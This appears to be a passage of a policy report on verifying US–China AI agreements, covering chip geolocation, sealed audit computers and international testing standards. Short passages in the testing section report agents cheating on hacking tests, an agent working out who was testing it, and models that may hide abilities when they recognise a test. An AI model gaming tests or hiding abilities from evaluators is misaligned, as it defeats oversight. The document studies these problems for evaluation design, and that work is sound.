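None of these methods is ready for a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six layers of checks, some in the chips, some in attached devices and some relying on staff, so that one failure doesn't ruin the whole system. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) nonetheless considers it workable to combine special hardware in data centres with a data centre that both sides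 have verified. It considers checks on AI in mobile devices, such as weapons, much less promising. Bessent's reported agreement on military AI would therefore be among the hardest to check.

Some researchers want to use these tools for much bigger agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and enforces the limit by tracking chips. That would require knowing where nearly all chips are. Checking one test result would require far less, perhaps monitoring a single data centre.

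### Locating exported chips

American politicians have wanted to check the location of chips mainly to catch smugglers. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of confirming their location before they could be exported. Two months later, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the idea. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work points out that the location of chips is also one of the first things a verifier of an international AI agreement needs to know.

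The simplest method measures delay. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can't be farther away than

distance = (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore messages a chip and gets a reply 5 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 750 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. The chip could be in Johor, just across the border, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow network can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

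This check would have helped the American officer who inspected dummy servers in a Southeast Asian warehouse, because a dummy server can't sign a message. But the check is only as reliable as the protection of the secret key. It also doesn't show who is using the chip or for what, so a Chinese company renting chips in Johor would pass. And it would cover only chips whose makers had built it in, and Huawei has no reason to do that for the United States government.

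China objects to tracking functions in exported chips. On 31 July 2025 its Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip, citing American calls for such functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Beijing had commercial reasons to discourage purchases of the H20, but a customer also has good reason to distrust a feature that a rival government demanded and only the seller fully understands. A system for both countries would need devices that engineers from each could take apart, installed in both American and Chinese data centres.

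### A sealed test from start to finish

Suppose that Heron's American developer says the model scored 12% on a hacking test, and Chinese officials want to check. The developer won't give them the weights. The Chinese testers won't give the developer their questions, because it could train Heron on the answers. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built a system for this kind of dispute. It uses a "trusted execution environment", a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. A version for two governments could work like this:

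1. The developer runs Heron's weights through a standard formula that produces a short fingerprint, and publishes the result. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint, but nobody can work back from it to the weights.
2. The Chinese testers publish a fingerprint of their questions and marking program, so that they can't alter them later.
3. Both sides inspect the software for the sealed computer. When the computer starts, its hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement. Each side checks that this matches the version it inspected.
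4. The computer creates a new encryption key. The developer uses it to send the weights, and the testers use it to send the questions. Neither can read the other's material.
5. The computer calculates the fingerprint of the weights it has received and stops if this differs from the published one.
6. The computer runs the test, marks the answers and erases everything but the score. It signs a statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and posts this in a public log.
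7. When Heron goes on sale, the developer's servers run it in the same kind of sealed environment. They check the weights against the log and attach a signed statement to each answer.

Without the last step, the score could be accurate for a model that nobody uses. The developer would also have to repeat the test whenever it retrained Heron, even slightly, because the fingerprint would no longer match.

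The score itself reveals very little. A whole number from 0 to 100 carries less than 7 bits of information, while the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up trillions of bits. But a series of scores reveals more than a single score does, so the two sides would need to limit the number of test runs.

Each participant would still have to take some things on trust:

| Participant | What it can check | What it must trust |
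|---|---|---|
| Heron's developer | The software on the sealed computer | That the hardware keeps the weights secret and the marking program doesn't leak them |
| Chinese testers | The software, the signatures and the fingerprints | That nobody can forge the hardware's signature, and that the developer has no stronger model in secret use |
| American government | The score and the public log | That the computer gives Chinese testers nothing beyond the score |
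| Heron's customers | The signed statement that comes with each answer | That the test measured something relevant to them |

The signature is the hardest item for China. The best-known makers of suitable hardware, including Amazon, AMD, Intel and Nvidia, are all American, and Chinese testers may not believe that these companies would refuse a request from their own government. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on hardware from several makers. If an American and a Chinese machine gave the same score, each side could rely on its own machine. But a flaw in either machine could then expose the weights and questions, so the developer would be giving up some secrecy to make the result more credible.

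Sending the weights to a machine in a neutral country could also require an export licence, so it would be simpler to keep one sealed machine in each country and let the other side's engineers inspect it.

Schnabl and colleagues tried their system on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, with 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The sealed part of the rented Amazon computer couldn't use a graphics chip, so it produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. The researchers expect sealed graphics chips could bring the cost down to about five times that of ordinary ones. At the time, though, a sealed environment couldn't extend across several such chips, which a frontier model would need.

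To fit the model into memory, they also had to store its weights less precisely. This compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the original, so the computer had certified an accurate score for a weaker model. In a test for dangerous skills, such a difference could make a model that exceeds a limit appear to fall below it, so inspectors should insist on a computer large enough to run the version that customers get.

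OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has piloted a similar approach with the UK Institute and Anthropic. Lawfare argues that developers and governments could use it at scale now. That seems right for partners who already work together. But an American company and a Chinese institute would rely on the hardware for much of the trust that Anthropic and the UK Institute already had.

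Sealing the test so that only the score leaves the computer also prevents native speakers from reading the models' answers and catching the automated grader's mistakes, a safeguard that the international network found essential. The testers would have to find the grader's faults beforehand by running the same test on an open-weight model and reading all of its answers.

### What nuclear inspections teach

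Sacks's contrast with the Cold War makes nuclear verification sound easier than it was. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban on nuclear tests needed on-site inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty that the two countries signed that year left out underground tests.

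The inspections would have given each side both reassurance and a chance to spy, and the same is true of inspecting AI data centres. An inspector who wants to know whether a training run exceeded a limit may ask how many chips there are, how they connect and how busy they are. The answers could also show how fast the country can assemble computing power and which sites do military work. Daley describes a vicious circle in which fear of spying reduces access, reduced access leaves more doubt, and opponents of an agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. Better AI makes this worse because it helps inspectors draw conclusions from seemingly harmless data.

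Daley's remedy is to design each check so that it answers one question and the inspected country can see exactly what information left. The sealed test does this well because its output is a single number. Monitoring a whole data centre does this much less well, so there is good reason to start with test results, even though they cannot reveal hidden models.

The other lesson is that verification methods can take decades to develop. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and trying out methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. If governments wait for an AI agreement before starting this work, the models could change several times before the methods are ready. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that the foreseeable problems with AI are manageable if governments prepare. It recommends developing affordable ways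 to check hardware without exposing secrets, and setting up an incomplete system early so that governments can close its gaps quickly when they have the political will.

Few people are doing this work, especially in China. Cankaya reported after the Berkeley meeting that mainland China had essentially no community working on verification for AI treaties. The Safe AI Forum paper, which has Chinese co-authors, is a sign of change, and so is *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong of Tsinghua University. Dong argues for records that developers can't secretly alter and proofs that don't reveal a model's weights, and wants outsiders to hold some of the evidence so that nobody has to trust the developer.

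American and Chinese scientists could begin without an agreement or access to anyone's secrets. They could run a sealed test in each country on Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already public, and then repeat the test openly. Both sides could work out the correct score themselves, so they would quickly learn whether the sealed computers had given the right result. Soviet and American scientists did something similar in 1988 when they measured each other's nuclear explosions, though their countries' negotiations were much further along.

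## What would shared testing standards contain, and who would keep them?

A shared testing standard would set out how to run a test, how to report the result and what score should cause concern. Testers in several countries already agree on much of the method, but their governments have not agreed on how much danger is acceptable or who should maintain the standard. Canada, Britain, China and a group of 20 countries have each proposed or founded a body that might maintain it, but none yet has the support of both the United States and China.

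### Why two honest testers get different scores

Suppose British and American testers both run the same 50 hacking tasks on Heron, the imaginary model from earlier. Even if both teams are competent and honest, the British could report that it solved 20% of the tasks and the Americans 60%.

The American and British testers may have worded their instructions differently, which probably explains much of the 9.4-point gap between their scores on a reading test in 2024. The Americans may also have given Heron a program that scans networks for weak points, while the British left it to write its own. In that case, the American score is a better guide to what a well-equipped hacker could do with Heron, and the British score is a better guide to what Heron can do by itself.

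Testers also limit how much computing an agent can use. The UK Institute has found that raising this limit changes a model's measured ability and how fast frontier models seem to be improving. In the joint exercise on agents, however, doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes. The results probably differ because newer models make better use of long attempts. The Institute and Irregular, a security company, found that testers need high limits to see how well recent models can hack. Testing with a limit that was generous in 2025 could therefore miss much of a newer model's ability.

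The joint exercises showed that the language of the test and the choice of automated grader also matter. Graders have to decide what to do about cheating, which the UK Institute has found in all its tests of hacking ability. For example, an agent told to break into a server might find the password in a file that the testers forgot to delete. One team could count this as a success because the agent got in, while another could discard the attempt because it isn't evidence of hacking skill.

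Some models can work out a lot about who is testing them. The UK Institute put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite the Institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who was operating it and worked out some of the Institute's recent research. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or hide an ability. If the British environment looks artificial and the American one looks real, the two teams may be measuring different behaviour.

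According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected to the lack of standardisation between the British and American institutes. Their objection is reasonable, because a developer with two scores for one model can't easily tell which to act on and can quote whichever looks better.

### Twenty per cent or 89%

The number of attempts alone can produce a huge gap. Suppose Heron succeeds at a task 20% of the time, and no attempt affects the next. It fails a single attempt with probability 0.8, so it fails ten in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is therefore

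1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Heron scores 20% if a tester reports its average success rate per attempt, but 89% if the tester reports how often it succeeds at least once in ten attempts. The second figure would be 67% with five attempts and 99% with 20.

The relevant score depends on the attacker. A hacker who can keep trying unnoticed should expect a success rate close to 89%, but one whose first failure will set off an alarm should expect 20%.

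The calculation works only if the attempts are independent. Heron might instead solve the same 10 of the 50 tasks every time and never solve the other 40. Its average would still be 20%, but extra attempts wouldn't solve any more tasks. A report that gives only the average can't distinguish these cases, although a patient attacker would complete many more tasks if the attempts were independent.

Luck also affects test results. If the true success rate is 20%, a tester who makes ten attempts will see no successes about 11% of the time, and four or more about 12% of the time. Reducing the margin of error to two percentage points takes roughly 1,500 attempts. Since long attempts are expensive, the UK Institute has published a tool that keeps running a test where the result is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. Two teams using the tool would still have to agree on how much precision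 is enough.

### What a standard has to fix

A standard for Heron's hacking test would need at least five parts. The details below are only an illustration.

1. Threat: an unskilled criminal uses the model to break into a small company's network and can keep trying unnoticed.
2. Procedure: testers get the model without its filters, give it a fixed set of tools and make ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. People read a sample of the transcripts to catch cheating and grading mistakes.
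3. Report: testers give both the average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once, with margins of error. They repeat part of the test with different prompts.
4. Threshold: the model crosses it unless testers can rule out that it solves half the tasks at least once.
5. Consequence: the developer tells the government within two days and holds back the model until testers have checked its safeguards again.

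The threat determines much of the rest of the standard. Because this criminal can retry, the threshold uses the share of tasks solved at least once rather than the average. The threshold also counts uncertainty against the developer. If Heron solves 45% of the tasks with a margin of error of eight points, the true figure could be above 50%, so the consequence applies. Testing for this one threat in one language could use up to 1.25 billion tokens.

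Governments and companies don't yet agree on which threats to test. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists advanced cyber threats, some kinds of autonomous behaviour, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The American order of June 2026 uses only hacking ability to decide which models to examine, and China's compulsory review deals mainly with content.

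Definitions can change the results too. In October 2026 NIST and two American security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that an agent following an attacker's hidden instructions counts as instructed. A British team that counted such hijackings would report more incidents than an American team applying the agencies' definition to the same transcripts.

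### Why methods are easier to share

A government loses little by publishing its methods. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that the UK Institute would not disclose its detailed results or methods, to prevent manipulation. But the Institute has since published much of its testing software, and in June 2026 it added the Engineering Playbook, a guide for anyone who wants to build a testing platform. Another country could use the guide without learning what the Institute knows about any particular model.

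Test questions lose their value if they leak. NIST has started a testbed programme that measures models on data it holds back, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Under a shared standard, countries could likewise agree on the type and difficulty of the questions, and each could write its own set and keep it secret. To check that the sets were equally hard, their institutes could each run their own set on the same few open-weight models and compare the scores.

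Agreeing on a threshold is harder because it means deciding how much danger to accept, and crossing it costs a company money. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In these policies, companies set their own thresholds, for instance for a model's ability to help develop biological weapons. Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the need to define harms and acceptable risks first among the gaps in AI safety policy.

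The same test score can also indicate different levels of risk in different countries. A model that is mediocre at hacking is a greater threat to a country whose hospitals run old software than to a country that fixes flaws quickly.

Some people object to acting on a model's ability before it has hurt anyone. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said governments should deal with actual harm and "not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm", as quoted in Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. That approach is reasonable for a product that its maker can withdraw, but it works badly for open-weight models because nobody can recall them.

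In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that the existing AI institutes develop common ways to measure models' abilities, risks and safeguards, and that each government then decide whether to put them into law (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI*, 2026). OpenAI said it did not intend this as a system of licences or compulsory testing before release. The company has an obvious interest in avoiding such a system, but its plan is also close to what governments have agreed on so far.

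### What the existing documents cover

None of the main official documents contains all five parts for a dangerous ability. NIST's work is voluntary and mostly about method. Besides the incident practices, NIST published draft guidance in January 2026 on how to run automated benchmark tests of language models and report the results.

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI in which the United States, Britain, Canada and China take part. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, including whether it assesses risks and assigns responsibility for them. An auditor can certify that a company meets the standard, but this doesn't show what the company's models can do. An older standard for laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, may be more useful to AI testers. It requires laboratories in many fields to show that their methods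 work and to estimate the uncertainty of their measurements.

In January 2026 the European standards body ETSI published a cyber security standard for AI systems, EN 304 223. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) says the standard has 13 principles covering an AI system's life from design to disposal. They protect the system from attacks such as poisoned training data, but do not test whether someone could use the system to attack others. Two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for the EU's AI Act, mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to frontier testing, but it lets developers define their own levels of acceptable risk.

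China's content standard is the only document here with official pass marks, and those apply to training data and refusals. The safety framework from TC260, the Chinese standards committee, isn't binding.

| Document | Main subject | Common threshold for a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| NIST guidance | Benchmark tests and incidents | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | No |
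| ETSI EN 304 223 | Protecting AI systems from attack | No |
| EU code of practice | Serious risks from general-purpose models | No, developers set their own |
| China's content standard | Training data and refusals | No |
| International network's guidance | Choosing, running and recording tests | No |

The documents overlap most on good management, such as assessing risks and dealing with problems throughout a system's life. They overlap much less on testing for dangerous abilities, partly because the science is young. The Frontier Model Forum called the measurement of AI safety "still relatively immature" in its *Issue Brief* on early best practices.

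Voluntary standards can become compulsory later. Australia based its security rules for smart devices, in force since March 2026, on an earlier ETSI standard. Similarly, the UK Institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wanted to help establish practices that could later inform formal AI standards, but that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers.

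### Accepting another country's test

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test instead of repeating it. Suppose the UK Institute tests Heron to an agreed standard and sends its report to Canada. Canadian officials could accept the score without access to the model. Accepting the score wouldn't oblige them to accept Britain's decision about what to do next, so they could still apply a stricter threshold.

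Canada would first need to know that the British testers were competent, that they had tested the version on sale and that they would report any later changes to the model. It would also want the right to ask for a new test if the results looked wrong. A signed record from a sealed computer could help prove which model the testers had examined, but not that they had chosen a good test.

Mutual recognition could ease the conflict with export controls. If Britain accepted an American test, the developer would not have to send an unreleased model to anyone outside the United States, or give them access to a version without safeguards. But Britain would have to trust the US Center, and any foreign government would hesitate to do so after reports that officials had blocked some of the Center's findings. Britain would also lose the second opinion that made the joint tests useful.

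Governments already have a shared standard for testing the security of computer products, the Common Criteria. In 1998 the United States, Britain, Canada, France and Germany agreed to accept one another's certificates under it. More than 30 countries now take part, but China does not. In 2014 the members limited recognition mainly to basic evaluations and to products tested against jointly written requirements. More demanding evaluations largely stayed national. Countries are likely to divide frontier AI tests in the same way, accepting each other's public benchmark scores long before they rely on each other's secret hacking tests.

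Australia may be the first to try something similar for frontier AI. On 10 November 2026 its government announced plans for compulsory safety requirements, including independent evaluation, and a new regulator to enforce them. A parliamentary committee later suggested that companies training models abroad could meet the requirements through the network of AI safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee's recommendations don't change the law, and the regulator would still have to decide which institutes' tests to accept.

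Britain and Canada have promised less. In the text of their renewed partnership, published by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Great Britain* (2026), they aim for recognition of good AI security practices but don't mention recognising each other's tests.

### Who might keep the standard?

Any world body has to take into account the opposition of President Trump, who told the UN General Assembly in September that worldwide AI regulation was a "globalist scheme". He also called warnings about AI safety a "hoax", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

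Earlier, at a meeting in North Carolina, the American hosts had persuaded all the G20 countries, including China, to endorse the Carolina Principles. These non-binding guidelines favour separate rules for each industry and discourage governments from creating new regulatory bodies for AI. They also encourage governments and companies to work more closely on vetting new technologies, which leaves some room for shared tests. G20 leaders are due to consider the principles at their Miami summit in December.

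| Body or proposal | Members or supporters | Powers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology stability board (Canada's proposal) | None yet | Would evaluate models before release | Unlikely under Trump | No public commitment |
| Manchester Compact (Britain's proposal) | Britain hopes for the whole G20 | Not decided | Opposed to global regulation, but might accept something weaker | Possible |
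| International institution in the September Call | Leaders or ministers of 20 countries, and the head of the European Commission | Would set standards, support verification and call states together | Not an original signatory | Not an original signatory |
| United Nations | 193 countries | No power to test models at present | Member, but against global regulation | Member, and wants the UN at the centre |
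| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries | No testing powers announced | Very unlikely to join | Founder and host |

### How the Financial Stability Board works

Canada's proposal is named after and modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. The board's members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 economies and the European Union, among them the United States, China, Britain and Canada. The board can't fine a bank or overrule a government, and its charter creates no legal obligations.

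Its members promise to apply international financial standards at home, then review one another's progress and publish the results. A government that falls behind has to explain itself to the others, and foreign regulators may become more wary of its banks.

Every year the board publishes a list of banks whose failure could damage the world economy. Supervisors score the largest banks on about a dozen indicators, such as size and links to other banks. Those above a cut-off go on the list, and their national regulators make them hold extra capital. The system therefore has most of the parts an AI testing standard would need: a defined threat, a measurement procedure, a threshold and a consequence.

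Agreement on standards doesn't guarantee that countries will adopt them quickly, though. In December 2017 an international committee of bank supervisors finished its last big package of capital rules in response to the financial crisis. Eight years later, American regulators had still not put it into force.

### Does the analogy hold?

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, have promoted a "technology stability board" abroad. In September Solomon discussed it with other G7 ministers and said it would evaluate models before release to check that they did what they were supposed to, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. On 3 December he said Canada wanted to set something up "very quickly". But when reporters asked whether the board was confirmed, he said only that Canada was working with its allies, Global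 News reported.

The analogy with finance is good in some respects. A dangerous AI model, like a failing bank, can cause damage far beyond the country that supervises it, and in both fields a few large companies account for much of the risk. The two fields are also starting to overlap. The Financial Stability Board has described AI as a threat to financial stability, according to *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026). Andrew Bailey, who chairs the board and is governor of the Bank of England, has called for more international cooperation on testing new AI models, according to *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (Smout and Piper).

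But Solomon wants the new board to evaluate models itself, while the Financial Stability Board coordinates national regulators and leaves the inspection of individual banks to them. To evaluate models, the new board would need its own testers, secure computers and access to unreleased models. The American government might well treat that access as an export. A board that only compared national tests would be cheaper and closer to the Financial Stability Board.

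The financial board also relies on regulators who already have legal power over banks. Most AI testing bodies have no such power over developers, so they could not enforce a technology stability board's recommendation to delay a model. Banks publish accounts under detailed rules, while AI testers still disagree about how many attempts a test should allow.

Politics may be the biggest difference. In 2009 the United States had just been through a financial crisis and wanted common rules. Now it has most of the leading AI companies and a president who opposes such rules, and its relations with Canada are poor after Canada pulled out of trade talks. Canada could start a board with willing countries, but their strongest way to put pressure on developers would be to limit access to their markets, and a developer could respond by releasing its models in those countries later or not at all.

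### The September Call and the United Nations

On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a joint appeal at the UN. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 signatories, including Carney, the leaders of Germany, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, though the call remains open to others.

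The signatories want companies to accept compulsory testing before deployment and give qualified outside evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. They don't propose any thresholds, so countries that support the idea could still disagree about when they should first meet.

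António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, backed exploring such an institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The UN already has an independent scientific panel on AI, which published a brief on loss of human control at the same time. The panel can give countries without their own testers a common account of the evidence, but it has no right to examine a company's models. Creating an institution with that right would probably take a treaty, which would bind only the countries that joined.

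Emmanuel Macron, the French president, organised a separate appeal in November. Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, backed independent assessments and a public directory of results that are safe to publish, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. A directory could still be useful if each entry listed the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget, because readers need those details to tell which scores are comparable.

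### Britain's compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit, and Andy Burnham wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" when they meet in his home region on 27 and 28 November 2027. He has proposed four safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*:

- people must stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene;
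- developers must be open about risks and report incidents;
- independent experts must be able to assess how well companies manage those risks;
- the public must benefit, for instance through science and medicine.

The UK Institute is expected to publish proposed international technical standards before the Miami summit. These standards will probably matter more than the wording of the safeguards, because most governments could accept the four principles and still test models in completely different ways.

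Burnham also looks to 2008 as a model. According to Respekt's *Británie má v plánu navrhnout globální pravidla pro regulaci AI*, he told the UN that the G20 had agreed on principles which each country then applied in its own way. This approach may suit Trump better than a new regulator. It also suits other governments that want to stay free to choose their own approach. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could monitor models differently.

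British officials seem to know the diplomacy will be difficult. Politico, as reported by the Greek news site Enikos, expects Burnham to avoid a big move in Miami and begin private talks instead. A senior figure familiar with the British discussions said the approach might have to resemble a "coalition of the willing". That would be quicker than waiting for every G20 member, but without the United States and China it would leave out the governments with the most influence over frontier developers, and Trump will still be president when the leaders meet in Manchester.

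### China's organisation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. The organisation is an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, which makes it more formal than anything Canada or Britain has achieved so far.

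The organisation's members say they want to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair, but they have announced no power to test models or set thresholds. Xi Jinping presented it as a response to the Global South's call, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres, who attended the launch, said the governance of AI could not be left to a handful of countries or companies. The organisation may appeal most to countries that have no frontier developers and want access to the technology as much as protection from it.

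The United States is very unlikely to join a body that China founded and hosts, and its allies would hesitate to send test results there. But countries don't have to choose one side. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, signed the September Call two months after his country joined the Chinese organisation.

### A more modest arrangement

Several bodies could share the work. The international testing network is the best place to develop methods, because several of its members run tests and have already found mistakes in each other's work. But China isn't a member, so the network could pass its more settled methods to the ISO/IEC committee, where American and Chinese experts already work together. Governments could then set their own thresholds and discuss the differences at the G20 or the UN.

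ISO standards commonly take about three years to write, and a hacking test can become too easy in much less time. The committee would do better to standardise how testers report results than to choose the tests. For example, it could require testers to report the number of attempts, the computing budget, the tools and the margin of error with every score. That rule would remain useful after the models and questions changed.
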